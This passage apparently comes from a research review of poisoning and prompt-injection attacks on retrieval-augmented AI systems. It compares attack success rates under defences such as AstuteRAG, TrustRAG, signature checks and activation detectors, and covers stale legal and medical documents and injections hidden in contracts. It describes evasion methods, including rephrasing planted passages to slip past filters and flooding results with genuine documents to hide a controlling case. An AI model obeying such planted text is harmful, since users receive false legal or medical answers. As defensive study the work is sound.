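| GPT-4o-mini | 85 | 76 | 48 | 49 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74 | 61 | 20 | 41 | 14 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 60 | 22 | 41 | 20 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52 | 46 | 23 | 26 | 7 | 51 |

AstuteRAG cut DenialRAG's success rate to 8% on GPT-5.2 in all three datasets but left it at 75% to 86% on Mistral-7B. A small model may have learned fewer of the answers and so have less to set against the retrieved document. That can't be the whole explanation, because AstuteRAG also did almost nothing for DeepSeek-V4-flash and little for GPT-5-mini. Operators would have to test the defence on the model they run.

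With AstuteRAG, the success rates of all five attacks on GPT-5.2 fell to between 4% and 12%, including prompt injection, which had reached 99% on HotpotQA. These figures are also less reassuring than they look, because the model could have produced them either by judging each passage well or by ignoring the passages and answering from memory. Zhurekbay and colleagues report only attack success under the defences, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The difference matters a great deal to an operator whose documents are newer than the model.

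InstructRAG worked well on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-flash but hardly at all on Mistral-7B. On GPT-5.2, it also reduced the success rate of CorruptRAG-AK, the attack that most resembles an update, from 84% to 24%. False updates therefore succeed so often on recent models partly because the instructions do not encourage doubt. Zhurekbay and colleagues did not test the defences on GPT-5.5, so it is unknown whether sceptical instructions help there.

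They suggest that TrustRAG's check against the model's memory may fail when a planted passage explains why it conflicts with that memory, for instance by presenting the false answer as a correction. The averages don't fit this well. DenialRAG explains the conflict most fully, yet it lost 32 points under TrustRAG, more than any other attack. PoisonedRAG offers no explanation and lost only 3.

TrustRAG may be detecting the form of the passages instead. DenialRAG and AuthChain lost the most, and both build a relatively long passage by the same general method, so clustering could separate their texts from the others more easily. Bin Munir and colleagues also describe TrustRAG's check against memory as optional. CorruptRAG-AK's loss of 13 points is consistent with the argument that memory can't refute an update, but that argument doesn't fully explain the pattern, as PoisonedRAG's result shows.

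### Why the remainder on HotpotQA is so uniform

With RobustRAG, the five attacks succeed at similar rates on HotpotQA, from 32% to 37% on GPT-5.2 and from 38% to 44% on Llama-3.1-8B. Without a defence, their success rates on GPT-5.2 range from 66% to 99%. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, the rates with RobustRAG are mostly below 20%.

This could be a real effect of the attacks. When the model reads passages one at a time, each planted document contributes about one vote for the false answer, whether it cites invented authorities or a supposed correction. The result then depends on the number of votes for the correct answer, and there are few on HotpotQA because most genuine passages contain only part of the answer.

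It could also come from the string matching that Zhurekbay and colleagues use to count successes. HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions, and a refusal such as "I do not know" contains the letters "no", so it could be counted as that answer. Other questions offer two names to choose between, and a system that fails to work out the answer may give the name the attacker wants by chance. Both errors would occur at similar rates under every attack.

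As a partial check, Zhao and colleagues replayed five attacks against a similar voting defence on Llama-3.1-8B and scored the replies with their stricter judge, which doesn't count refusals. On HotpotQA, 27% to 39% of the attacks still succeeded. Accidental string matches therefore cannot explain most of the remaining successes, at least on this model.

The check does not show that the planted documents caused all of those replies. Llama-3.1-8B got 32 of the 100 HotpotQA questions wrong before any attack, and some of those errors may happen to match the attacker's answer. The missing experiment is to run the voting defence with no planted document and count how often the false answer still appears. If the rate were near 30%, most of the apparent attack success on HotpotQA would be errors that the defence causes even without an attack.

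### False updates under defence

Zhao and colleagues tested MONOLOGUE, an attack that states the true answer and then reports a correction, against several defences on Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the attack's success rates, in percent, on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

| Defence | MONOLOGUE | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82, 82, 40 | 65, 49, 60 |
| Rewriting the retrieved passages | 63, 77, 39 | 58, 47, 49 |
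| InstructRAG | 71, 75, 50 | 57, 55, 40 |
| AstuteRAG | 30, 46, 21 | 35, 29, 32 |
| Voting among passages | 43, 39, 20 | 48, 34, 29 |

Rewriting a passage changes its wording but keeps its claims, so it does little to stop a false update. However, it reduced prompt injection on MS-MARCO from 48% to 15%, probably because a rewritten command no longer reads as a command.

InstructRAG did little to stop MONOLOGUE, and it barely affected the blunter attacks either. PoisonedRAG went from 34% to 31% on Natural Questions and stayed at 33% on HotpotQA, while AuthChain rose slightly on both. Zhao and colleagues credit MONOLOGUE's resistance to its narrative, which presents the false answer as a development rather than a contradiction. A simpler explanation is that sceptical instructions do little for this small model, which agrees with Zhurekbay and colleagues' results for DenialRAG on the same model.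 MONOLOGUE's rise from 40% to 50% on MS-MARCO could be chance, given only 100 questions.

Zhao and colleagues also describe MONOLOGUE as remaining effective under AstuteRAG. That is fair, since a success rate of 21% to 46% is still serious, but AstuteRAG removed 44% to 63% of the attack's successes. Although the attack conceded the old answer, the model's memory still counted against the new one. The voting defence did about as well, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much it reduced ordinary accuracy.

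### Filters that look for the shape of an attack

Bin Munir and colleagues propose TRIS, a defence that combines several kinds of evidence. It retrieves 50 passages, sorts them into three clusters with an encoder different from the retriever's, and keeps the largest cluster. It then removes any passage whose opening words closely match the question, as they do in PoisonedRAG's passages. The operator can also switch on a slower check, either for all questions or only for doubtful ones. In this check, a model answers the question from memory, compares each passage with its answer and removes those that strongly contradict it.

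With the two fast filters, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy under attack rose to within 2 to 16 points of accuracy without an attack. Nearly all of this improvement came from the filter for copied questions, which alone cut the success rate on Natural Questions to 4%.

An attacker can get past that filter by rephrasing the copied question. When Bin Munir and colleagues tried this, the retriever still returned an average of 4.97 of the 5 planted passages, and the filter caught almost none of them. The attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions items. Switching on the memory check reduced the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

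The clustering needs many passages. When the system retrieved only five, as in most of the attack studies, the attack succeeded on 85% to 93% of questions despite the defence.

The memory check keeps a contradictory passage that contains evidence of a legitimate update. This protects true updates but could also let false ones through, because a false update consists of exactly such evidence. The tests do not show how often this would happen, since they used PoisonedRAG and variants of it, which simply assert a false answer.

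Bin Munir and colleagues tested questions about events after the model's training cutoff. On ten of them, the memory check made no judgement and removed none of the 50 genuine passages, while the fast filters removed all 30 planted ones. The result is encouraging for facts that the model never learned. It does not cover facts that the model learned in an older version, such as the tribunal's 30 days, where the memory check has a definite but outdated answer to compare with.

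### Checking who wrote the document

With provenance checks, the operator verifies who wrote a document and how it entered the corpus, rather than judging whether its claims look true. If only the tribunal can sign its notices, an outsider's fake fails the check however plausible its wording, and a real extension to 45 days passes even though it contradicts what the model learned in training. Of the approaches in this section, only provenance treats the two notices differently for a reason connected to their truth.

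Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, applies the idea to government systems. When a document arrives, the system removes hidden characters, computes a fingerprint of the remaining text and checks a digital signature covering the fingerprint, the source and the time. It rejects documents without a valid signature. Each source also has a trust level τ, from 1.0 for official legal texts through 0.3 for public comments to 0.1 for unknown origin, and the retriever multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by this level:

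$$\text{score}'(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\cdot\tau(d)^{\alpha}$$

The operator sets α, which determines how much trust counts in the score. With α = 1, a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.27, while an agency publication (τ = 0.8) with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.48. An outsider can no longer get a document into the context merely by copying the question. However, for legal and medical questions the system excludes every document with τ below 0.8. That may suit a tax office, but a system that searches the open web would lose most of its documents.

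Patil also argues that if only a share p of a corpus's documents has valid signatures, attack success cannot exceed (1 − p) times its undefended rate. This bound holds when p is 1 and unsigned documents cannot enter, but the argument is weak for lower values. If the operator still admits some unsigned documents, an attacker needs to add only one about his chosen question, because the retriever searches for the closest passage regardless of how many signed documents cover other subjects.

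The more basic objection is that a signature identifies an author without guaranteeing that the author is honest. An employee with valid credentials, or anyone who steals them, can sign a false notice. Patil found that with signatures as the only defence, attacks by holders of valid credentials succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, exactly as often as with no defence. An insider who altered existing documents, instead of adding new ones, succeeded 17.5% of the time even against the full system. Patil proposes storing a fingerprint of each document to detect later changes, but this helps only if someone can tell authorised changes from unauthorised ones.

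To catch insiders, the full system also checks content. One check flags a new document that covers the same subject as an authoritative document but isn't nearly identical to it. Another flags a document if too few existing ones resemble it. Patil's main test used 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. In that test, the full system stopped every attack by someone who added documents, including one that changed $15,000 to $15,500, and raised no false alarms.

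These checks bring back the problem that provenance had avoided, because a genuine amendment is, almost by definition, on the same subject as an authoritative document without being identical to it. The system also measures similarity with vectors that mostly reflect subject matter. A similarity between 0.55 and 0.92 to an authoritative document counts as a possible contradiction, and anything from 0.75 up counts as support, so a similarity of 0.8 can count as both. An old page that says 30 days might therefore count as support for a notice that says 45.

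The test was fairly undemanding. The attacks succeeded only 8% to 13% of the time without a defence, far less often than in most other studies, and Patil simulated the signatures. The content checks also depend on the existing documents being trustworthy. When Patil planted false documents in 5% of the corpus before switching the system on, attack success rose to 5.7%, and with 20% it levelled off at about 13%. That is about the same as the highest rate measured without a defence, though Patil takes the plateau as a sign that some checks still worked.

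### Making new documents wait

An operator can also hold back each new document for a fixed period before the retriever may return it. The delay gives other people time to notice a fake, but does not itself test whether the document is true. This works for a widely read page that editors patrol, but much less well for a private file that nobody opens.

The delay also holds back true updates. If a fact changes λ times a year on average and the delay lasts D years, the system's answer is out of date for a fraction of roughly λD of the time, provided the gaps between changes are long compared with the delay. With a two-week delay, the answer is out of date about 0.4% of the time for a rule that changes once in ten years, and nearly half the time for a price that changes every month.

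The errors are also most common just after a rule changes, which is when people ask about it most. The operator could let documents from trusted sources skip the queue, but documents from an insider with valid credentials would then skip it too.

### Detecting a poisoned answer inside the model

The defences described so far change what the model reads or how the system combines answers. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) leaves both unchanged and checks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text.

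One detector records the activations in every layer at the last token of the input, just before the model replies. A second network learns from examples of correct and poisoned answers to place similar activation patterns close together. To classify a new reply, the detector finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label. On Natural Questions, with five open models of up to 13 billion parameters, it caught 98.2% to 99.4% of poisoned replies and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct ones.

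Those rates are impressive, but a 1% false-alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. With a share p of replies poisoned, a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance that a flagged reply is really poisoned is

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.98\,p}{0.98\,p+0.01\,(1-p)}$$

If one reply in 1,000 is poisoned, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. An operator could still send flagged replies to a human reviewer, but blocking them all would mostly block correct answers. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models generally don't offer.

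It is also unclear what the detector recognises. Tan and colleagues trained it on accurate passages with correct replies and poisoned passages with the attacker's answer. In ordinary question sets, poisoned passages will often contradict the model's memory, while accurate ones will often agree with it. The detector may therefore have learned to flag any conflict between context and memory, including conflicts caused by true updates. Genuine documents that correct an outdated memory would test this.

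Even a perfect detector that reads the model's activations could not tell a fake notice from a real one with the same wording, because the activations would be identical.

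## 2026: genuine documents that no longer apply

A superseded document, one whose content was once right but no longer applies, can mislead a retrieval-augmented system even though it is genuine. If the tribunal extends its appeal period from 30 days to 45, its old notice will still match the tribunal's archive word for word, but it will give the wrong appeal period.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often genuine documents that no longer apply make a model give up a correct answer. The study involves no attacker and no planted or falsified documents, and "poisoning" in the title refers only to the effect on the answer.

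Their legal example is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in 2024, ending four decades of courts deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A 2010 commentary explaining this deference was accurate in 2023 but out of date by 2025, although its text had not changed. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, notes that lawyers must check that a case is still "good law" before they rely on it. A retriever that ranks passages by closeness to the question does not check this.

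### 317 reversals

Ahmed and colleagues used dated official sources to collect 317 questions whose correct answers had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. In one medical example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even when the heart still pumped normally.

Each question comes with a current answer, an old answer and a very short document supporting each. The document contains only a heading with a year and a statement of the recommendation, rather than the text of the official source. A full guideline would also contain reasons and perhaps a notice that it had been replaced, so the results may not carry over exactly to complete documents.

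The first measure is the share of correct answers that a superseded document overturns:

$$P_m=\frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_m(q_i,d_i)\neq y_i^{*}\right]$$

E_m is the set of questions that model m answers correctly without a document, d_i is the superseded document for question q_i, and y_i* is the current answer. The measure leaves out questions the model already got wrong, and counts both unclear replies and replies that give the old answer as lost. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the final human labels on 185 of 200.

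### Correct answers lost

With a neutral heading and no instruction about the document, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its 53 correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37% of its 51. When the prompt instructed the models to follow the document over their training, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction caused the loss of 19 more correct answers and restored none of those already lost.

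Without the instruction, a heading that called the document "most current" raised Qwen's losses from 37% to 61%, but Llama's only from 30% to 34%. With the instruction, the heading made no measurable difference.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers lost in each subject. Ahmed and colleagues prompted the four open models to follow the document. They do not give a separate prompt wording for GPT-5.5.

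| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 26 | 11 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without a document, depending on the subject. When given a document that no longer applied, it missed 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without one. Its results for software and platform policy come from only 18 and 15 questions, respectively.

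The models differed more from each other in law than in medicine. Qwen2.5-7B lost 34 of 55 correct answers and Qwen2.5-72B lost 33 of 54, whereas Llama-3.1-8B lost 12 of 60, Llama-3.1-70B lost 26 of 75 and GPT-5.5 lost 12 of 46. The instruction also made less difference in law. With the neutral heading and no instruction, Qwen2.5-7B still lost 44% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 17%. The study does not explain why the Llama models lost a smaller share of their correct legal answers than the Qwen models. The Llama models' training data ends in December 2023, before *Loper Bright*, so a question about that decision would be among a Llama model's initially correct answers only if the model guessed the current rule.

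In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) also counted only questions that a model had answered correctly beforehand, but they edited passages to make them false. Across fifteen systems, telling the model to prioritize the documents raised the share of correct answers that were overturned by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the question set. On trivia questions, GPT-5.6 lost about 20% of its correct answers with that instruction and 8% when the prompt allowed it to rely on its own knowledge.

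The medical losses in Ahmed and colleagues' study are far larger, perhaps because the facts had changed recently. Twelve models scored 88% to 100% on older medical reversals but 61% to 90% on recent ones. Much of the training text about a recently abandoned treatment was probably written before the change, so a model may have learned the old answer as well as the new one. Wu and colleagues found that models give up their answers more readily when less confident. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether this explains their results.

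With current medical documents in place of the superseded ones, six open models gave the current answer on at least 86 of 87 questions. The current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers the models had previously got wrong. The models could therefore use documents, but they relied on the outdated ones almost as much. The comparison covers only medicine, so it does not show how well the models distinguished current from outdated documents in law.

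### Why a date is not enough

The second measure shows whether a model stops relying on a document once its content has expired. For 50 of the reversals, official sources gave a clear date on which the old rule ended. Ahmed and colleagues showed each model the same document and question twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. In one version the rule still applied, and in the other it had expired. The model chose between the old answer and the current one. If R_m is the share of questions on which model m chooses the old answer, the measure is:

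$$G_m=R_m(\text{still valid})-R_m(\text{expired})$$

A model scores a perfect 100 points if it always chooses the old answer while the rule applies and never afterwards. The prompts contained either the dates alone or the dates plus a sentence or small table stating when the rule ended.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
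| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Dates help so little because a document's date does not determine when its content stops applying. *Chevron* lasted for 40 years, while a price list may last a month. If a notice is from 2015 and the question is from 2025, the model cannot tell from those dates whether the rule changed in between. It would have to know about the change from training. If it is told that the rule ended in 2024, it only has to compare 2024 with 2025. Both large models did this almost perfectly, but the small ones often failed even when given the expiry date.

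The low scores are only partly evidence of poor reasoning, because the prompt with dates alone lacked a necessary fact. They are also ambiguous, because a model that always trusts the old document gets the same score of zero as one that knows the current rule and gives it for both dates, even though only the first would mislead somebody asking today.

Asking the model whether a document is outdated is a poor substitute for an expiry date. Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled all 87 superseded medical documents as superseded, but it also mislabelled 39 of the 87 current ones. When it was instructed in a separate prompt to answer the questions by following the document, it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers.

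An explicit record of replacement also helped in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), which tests a memory for agents that retires an old fact when a new one replaces it. Without this rule, accuracy on changing facts fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as ordinary retrieval (32%).

### How an expiry date reaches the answer

Ahmed and colleagues also took pairs of prompts that differed only in the date of the question and, in the two large models, copied the activations at that date from one prompt into the other. They then measured how much this changed the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

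Copying activations from the prompt where the rule still applied moved Qwen2.5-72B by 23.08 logits towards the old answer and Llama-3.1-70B by 7.82. Copying activations at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the models by 0.04 and 0.03 logits.

This result is less informative than it looks because the researchers made the swap at layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the text. The swap was therefore nearly the same as typing in the other date. Changing the date in the text itself moved the preference by 23.07 and 7.78 logits.

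They also traced the effect to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. In Llama it became clear at layer 31 and reached 75% of its full size by layer 39. In Qwen it became clear at layer 55 and reached 80% by layer 63. At first it came mainly from attention heads. The same heads also helped the models compare two dates without any document and check whether a number passed a threshold. In one Llama layer, a group of heads accounted for 39% of the effect in the expiry task, 36% in the date comparison and 35% in the number task. The models thus seem to handle expiry partly as an ordinary comparison, which they can't make if one of the two values is missing.

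The experiment used only 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched answers correctly. It therefore helps explain how a model succeeds, but not why it fails when it has only the document's date. It hasn't led to a repair either. In cases where a superseded document had overturned the answer of one of the two small models, the researchers replaced the activations at the last position of the prompt with those from a run without the document. This restored a preference for the current answer in 1 of 39 cases for Qwen and 2 of 37 for Llama.

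### Ranking newer documents higher

An operator could instead try to keep superseded documents out of the context, but similarity search is badly suited to this. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are about equally similar to a question about the policy.

The document that announces a change can also use different words from the one it replaces. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, collected 122 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later case overruled the earlier one, and asked whether each earlier case was still good law. Vector similarity search returned the overruling case among its top five results 17% of the time. Keyword search did so 89% of the time, because overruling opinions name the case they overrule. On 159 software vulnerabilities, described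 without their identifiers, keyword search found the notice of the fix 14% of the time. A method that first found the vulnerability report and then followed a stored link to the fix succeeded 97.5% of the time, but it requires someone to create and maintain those links.

Ahmed and colleagues tried a simpler method that adds the document's age to the ranking:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{similarity}+\text{recency}}{2}+\frac{\text{replacement}}{10}$$

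Similarity is the cosine between the document's vector and the question's. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and replacement is 1 if the document contains explicit language about superseding something and 0 if it doesn't. For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the new ranking reduced the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points:

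| Subject | Model | Similarity only (%) | With recency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 54.0 |
| Law | GPT-4o | 70.0 | 61.0 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 | 56.3 |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 62.1 | 52.9 |

All but the smallest of the four reductions were statistically significant. More than half of the answers were still poisoned in every case. These rates appear to include all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, so the model might have made some of the remaining errors even without any document.

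The formula suggests another reason for the modest gain. In an index covering 25 years, a document that is one year newer gains only 0.02, so the older one still ranks higher if its similarity is more than 0.04 higher. Language about superseding something adds 0.1 to a document's score, as much as being five years newer. False updates contain this sort of language, so the ranking could favor them.

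Without dates, the benefit was small and not significant, and the result got slightly worse in one of the four tests. With wrong dates, the ranking never selected the current document in any subject.

Favouring new pages also removes useful ones. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. When they ranked older pages lower, the share of searches with an outdated page in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with the right current page also fell, from 87% to 70%.

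They also tested giving the model both the current and outdated versions. The prompt included the current date and each passage's date, and told the model to prefer the newest information. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, it answered 81% correctly and 14% wrongly. Dates are more useful here than in Ahmed and colleagues' test, because the model can use them to tell which of two conflicting passages is newer, but the outdated passage still reduced accuracy.

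### What an attacker could do with a genuine document

None of these studies tests an attacker who promotes superseded documents on purpose. What follows is inference from their results.

Suppose the tribunal now allows 45 days for appeals and the opposing party doesn't want the client to file one. He can put the tribunal's genuine but outdated 30-day notice among the exhibits he sends, and her lawyer's firm will index it with the rest of the file. If she asks on day 35 whether she can still appeal, the system may tell her that she is too late. On the open web, an attacker could republish an archived page unchanged and use search-engine optimisation to raise its rank.

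Copying an old document can also make it look new. If the system dates documents by when they were uploaded, it will treat a 2015 notice uploaded this week as recent, and a ranking that favours new documents will promote it. Ahmed and colleagues' test with wrong dates shows how badly such a ranking can then fail.

Pages written in good faith may also help the attacker. When a long-standing rule changes, most existing pages still give the old version, so a vote among passages could produce the answer he wants even if he adds no pages of his own. Instructing the model to follow retrieved documents, which many operators have good reason to do, would also help him.

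Checks for fabrication would miss this attack because nothing is fabricated. The tribunal issued the notice, so its signature is valid, and a provenance check that favours official sources will rank it above most other documents. A comparison with the official copy finds no alterations, and a filter for prompt injection finds no instructions. Checking the notice against the model's memory could help if the model has learned the 45-day rule. If the rule changed after the training cutoff, the model's memory and the notice both give 30 days, so this check finds no conflict. Even an investigator who finds the old notice can't easily tell an attack from poor filing.

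An attacker who uses outdated documents has less freedom than one who writes his own text. He can bring back only an answer that was once right, so he needs a past rule that suits him. The system may also retrieve the current document, which could weaken the attack.

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), a separate benchmark from *RAG-Stress*, provides some evidence on such mixtures. It has no attacker either. A language model wrote errors into reference texts, and the researchers use one type of error to stand in for stale or mistaken content. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 79% of questions correctly without documents, 75% when the search returned only texts with this type of error, and 95% when it searched the whole collection, although about 79% of the retrieved passages then contained some corruption. Llama-3.1-8B scored 42%, 27% and 75% under the same conditions. The recovery might be smaller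 with superseded documents, because some of the corruptions in the mixture left the right answer in place, and the wrong answers were invented rather than once true.

A better defence would be to store effective dates, periods of validity and links between old and new documents, as Ahmed and colleagues recommend. In their experiment, large models used a stated expiry date almost perfectly. The operator would have to control who can write those records, because an attacker could otherwise mark the valid 45-day notice as expired. All the expiry dates in the experiment were true, so it did not test whether a model would question a false one.

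## 2023–2026: attacks on legal research and contract review agents

Much of the text that lawyers put into AI tools comes from their opponents. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, gives disclosed documents, letters, pleadings, witness statements and expert reports as examples. He argues that the opposing solicitor, rather than the judge, is the reader most likely to run a manipulated document through AI. A litigant only has to send the document for the opposing firm to load it into its own system, whereas an attacker on the open web first has to get a page indexed and ranked.

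This attacker is at a disadvantage because his name is on the document and a court can punish him. But the firm can't judge whether a document is accurate just by knowing who wrote it, and it can't exclude its opponent's documents because it has to answer them. Smith thinks the danger in disclosure is easy to overstate, since people wrote most disclosed documents before they expected a dispute. He sees more risk in material written once they expected litigation.

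### A statute without its controlling case

The force of a legal text depends on facts outside it. A judgment may bind courts in one state but not in another, and a later judgment can overrule it, as happened to *Chevron* in 2024. A judgment can also limit a statute without changing its wording.

Suppose the tribunal's rule gives clients 30 days from the date of a decision, but an appeal court has held that the period starts when the client receives the decision. A client who received hers on day 10 and asks on day 35 has five days left. A system that retrieves only the rule will tell her she is five days late, even though the rule is genuine and still in force.

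In *Reasoning Over Recall*, Kannan Murugapandian tested what happens when a system retrieves a statute without the case that controls it. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 239 questions from the LegalBench collection: 94 on hearsay, 95 on trademarks and 50 on whether a court has jurisdiction over a defendant. Each model answered every question with and without retrieved law, under three sets of instructions that each described a different style of judging, for a total of 4,302 trials.

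The experiment's database contained rules, constitutional amendments and leading cases, but the retriever skipped the controlling authority for each task. With B_q for the blocked sources, the model received

$$R_k(q,\,K\setminus B_q)$$

*Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* reports that the blocked source for hearsay was *Crawford v. Washington*, in which the Supreme Court restricted the use of certain out-of-court statements against criminal defendants. The retriever could still return the Federal Rules of Evidence, which list many exceptions that allow courts to admit hearsay.

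Overall accuracy fell from 87% without retrieval to 78% with it. *Judgement Day* (Murugapandian, 2026), a set of slides on the study, reports that accuracy fell from 77% to 56% on hearsay and by 2 points on jurisdiction, but did not change on trademarks. *Reasoning Over Recall*, however, reports losses on all three tasks. Weighted by the number of questions, hearsay accounts for about 95% of the overall drop.

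The 87% may be the accuracy of a majority vote, since *Reasoning Over Recall* calls it "ensemble accuracy". It can't be the average of the three models, because the slides give their individual accuracies without retrieval as 81% to 86%. Individually, the models lost 6 to 9 points.

Murugapandian's explanation is that the models knew *Crawford* from training but stopped applying it once they were given the rules. The hearsay questions are poorly suited to testing this. LegalBench's labels record only whether a statement meets the definition of hearsay, and the benchmark's builders deliberately left out the exceptions. *Crawford* concerns whether a court may admit a statement, so withholding it should not change the correct label. The list of exceptions may instead have led the models to answer whether a court would admit the statement. If so, the retrieved text still did harm, but not because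 it omitted *Crawford*.

A third condition, with both the rules and *Crawford* in the context, would have helped separate these explanations. Murugapandian also audited 25 wrong hearsay answers and found that in 40% of them the retrieved text wasn't relevant enough to the question. According to the slides, the set-up was an artificial worst case and covered 3 of LegalBench's 162 tasks, and nobody tested the results for statistical significance. The study is fair evidence that retrieving law can make answers worse, but much weaker evidence that a missing case was the reason.

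### How an opponent could use the gap

Murugapandian did not test an attacker. A litigant can't delete an appeal court's judgment from the other side's database, but may be able to keep it out of the search results by adding true documents. Suppose the other side's lawyer uses a system that searches the case file and published law together and returns five passages. The litigant sends a bundle containing the tribunal's rule, its guidance notes and several letters that quote both. If five passages from the bundle match the question more closely than the judgment does, the model never sees the judgment.

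Nothing in the bundle is false or out of date, so a check for fabricated text or expired rules would not detect the attack. The attack would fail if the system searched case law separately and reserved places for it. A search may also miss the judgment without an attack, as vector search usually missed the overruling case in Bacellar's tests.

A model that learned the controlling case in training might apply it despite what it retrieves. Murugapandian attributes the small loss on jurisdiction to a test so well known that retrieval could not suppress it, but a recent state court ruling would lack that protection. The operator's instructions may matter too. Accuracy fell by as much as 12.1 points when Murugapandian told the models to interpret texts strictly by their ordinary meaning, but one model lost only 3.8 points when the instructions favoured practical consequences.

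Professional rules offer limited protection. In the United States, a lawyer must generally tell the court about controlling authority that goes directly against her client, but this duty does not require her to send the other side a balanced set of documents.

Lawyers can find the missing case with a citator, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, which lists the later decisions that cite an authority and marks those that overruled or limited it. A RAG system could look up every authority it retrieves and add the controlling decisions before the model answers. Murugapandian recommends something similar, a database with stored links from each statute to the cases that govern it. The opponent's bundle can't alter these links, because the publisher maintains them. But citators cover published law, and there is no equivalent for private contracts.

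### Instructions hidden in contract language

In contract review, the user asks about a document that the other side wrote. The attacker therefore has to do little to get the text retrieved, since the system will read the contract anyway. Many operators put a small guard classifier in front of the model to scan incoming text for prompt injection.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, who all work for the contract-review company Ivo AI, tested eleven such guards in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026). They used 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The review question was whether a contract contains measurable service commitments, such as guaranteed response times.

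The researchers wrote fourteen templates for text to insert into contracts. Nine instruct an automated reader to reach a certain conclusion, leave something out or rely only on a chosen clause. Some of these use the blunt wording common in attacks on chatbots, while others look like drafting notes or ordinary clauses. Three contain no instruction, only a claim that the matter is already settled. The last two are harmless controls: a standard clause about notices, and a request that any AI reviewer include the contract's date. They inserted each text into 60 contracts from each collection.

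Several guards were unusable even before the researchers inserted anything. Two of them flagged more than 90% of the unaltered private contracts and every public one. Part of the reason is the length of contracts. A guard scores one chunk at a time and flags the contract if any chunk looks suspicious, and the median contract had 13 chunks. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of chunks, independently of each other, it would flag

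$$1-0.99^{13}\approx 12\%$$

of such contracts. Other guards rarely raised a false alarm but missed most of the attacks.

The table shows results on the private contracts for five guards and for two Claude models prompted to do the same job. The AUC here compares each altered contract with its own original. An AUC of 1 means the detector always scored the altered version higher, and 0.5 is chance.

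| Detector | Clean contracts flagged (%) | AUC, instruction inserted | AUC, harmless text inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 91.4 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| PIGuard | 8.6 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The Horizon Labs guard had the best AUC of the eleven, but its score also rose for harmless insertions, so it was mostly detecting edits to the contract. A list of five text patterns, which the researchers wrote beforehand from published attack phrases, flagged 0.3% of clean private contracts and caught 22% of the instructions. No guard both flagged fewer clean contracts and caught more instructions.

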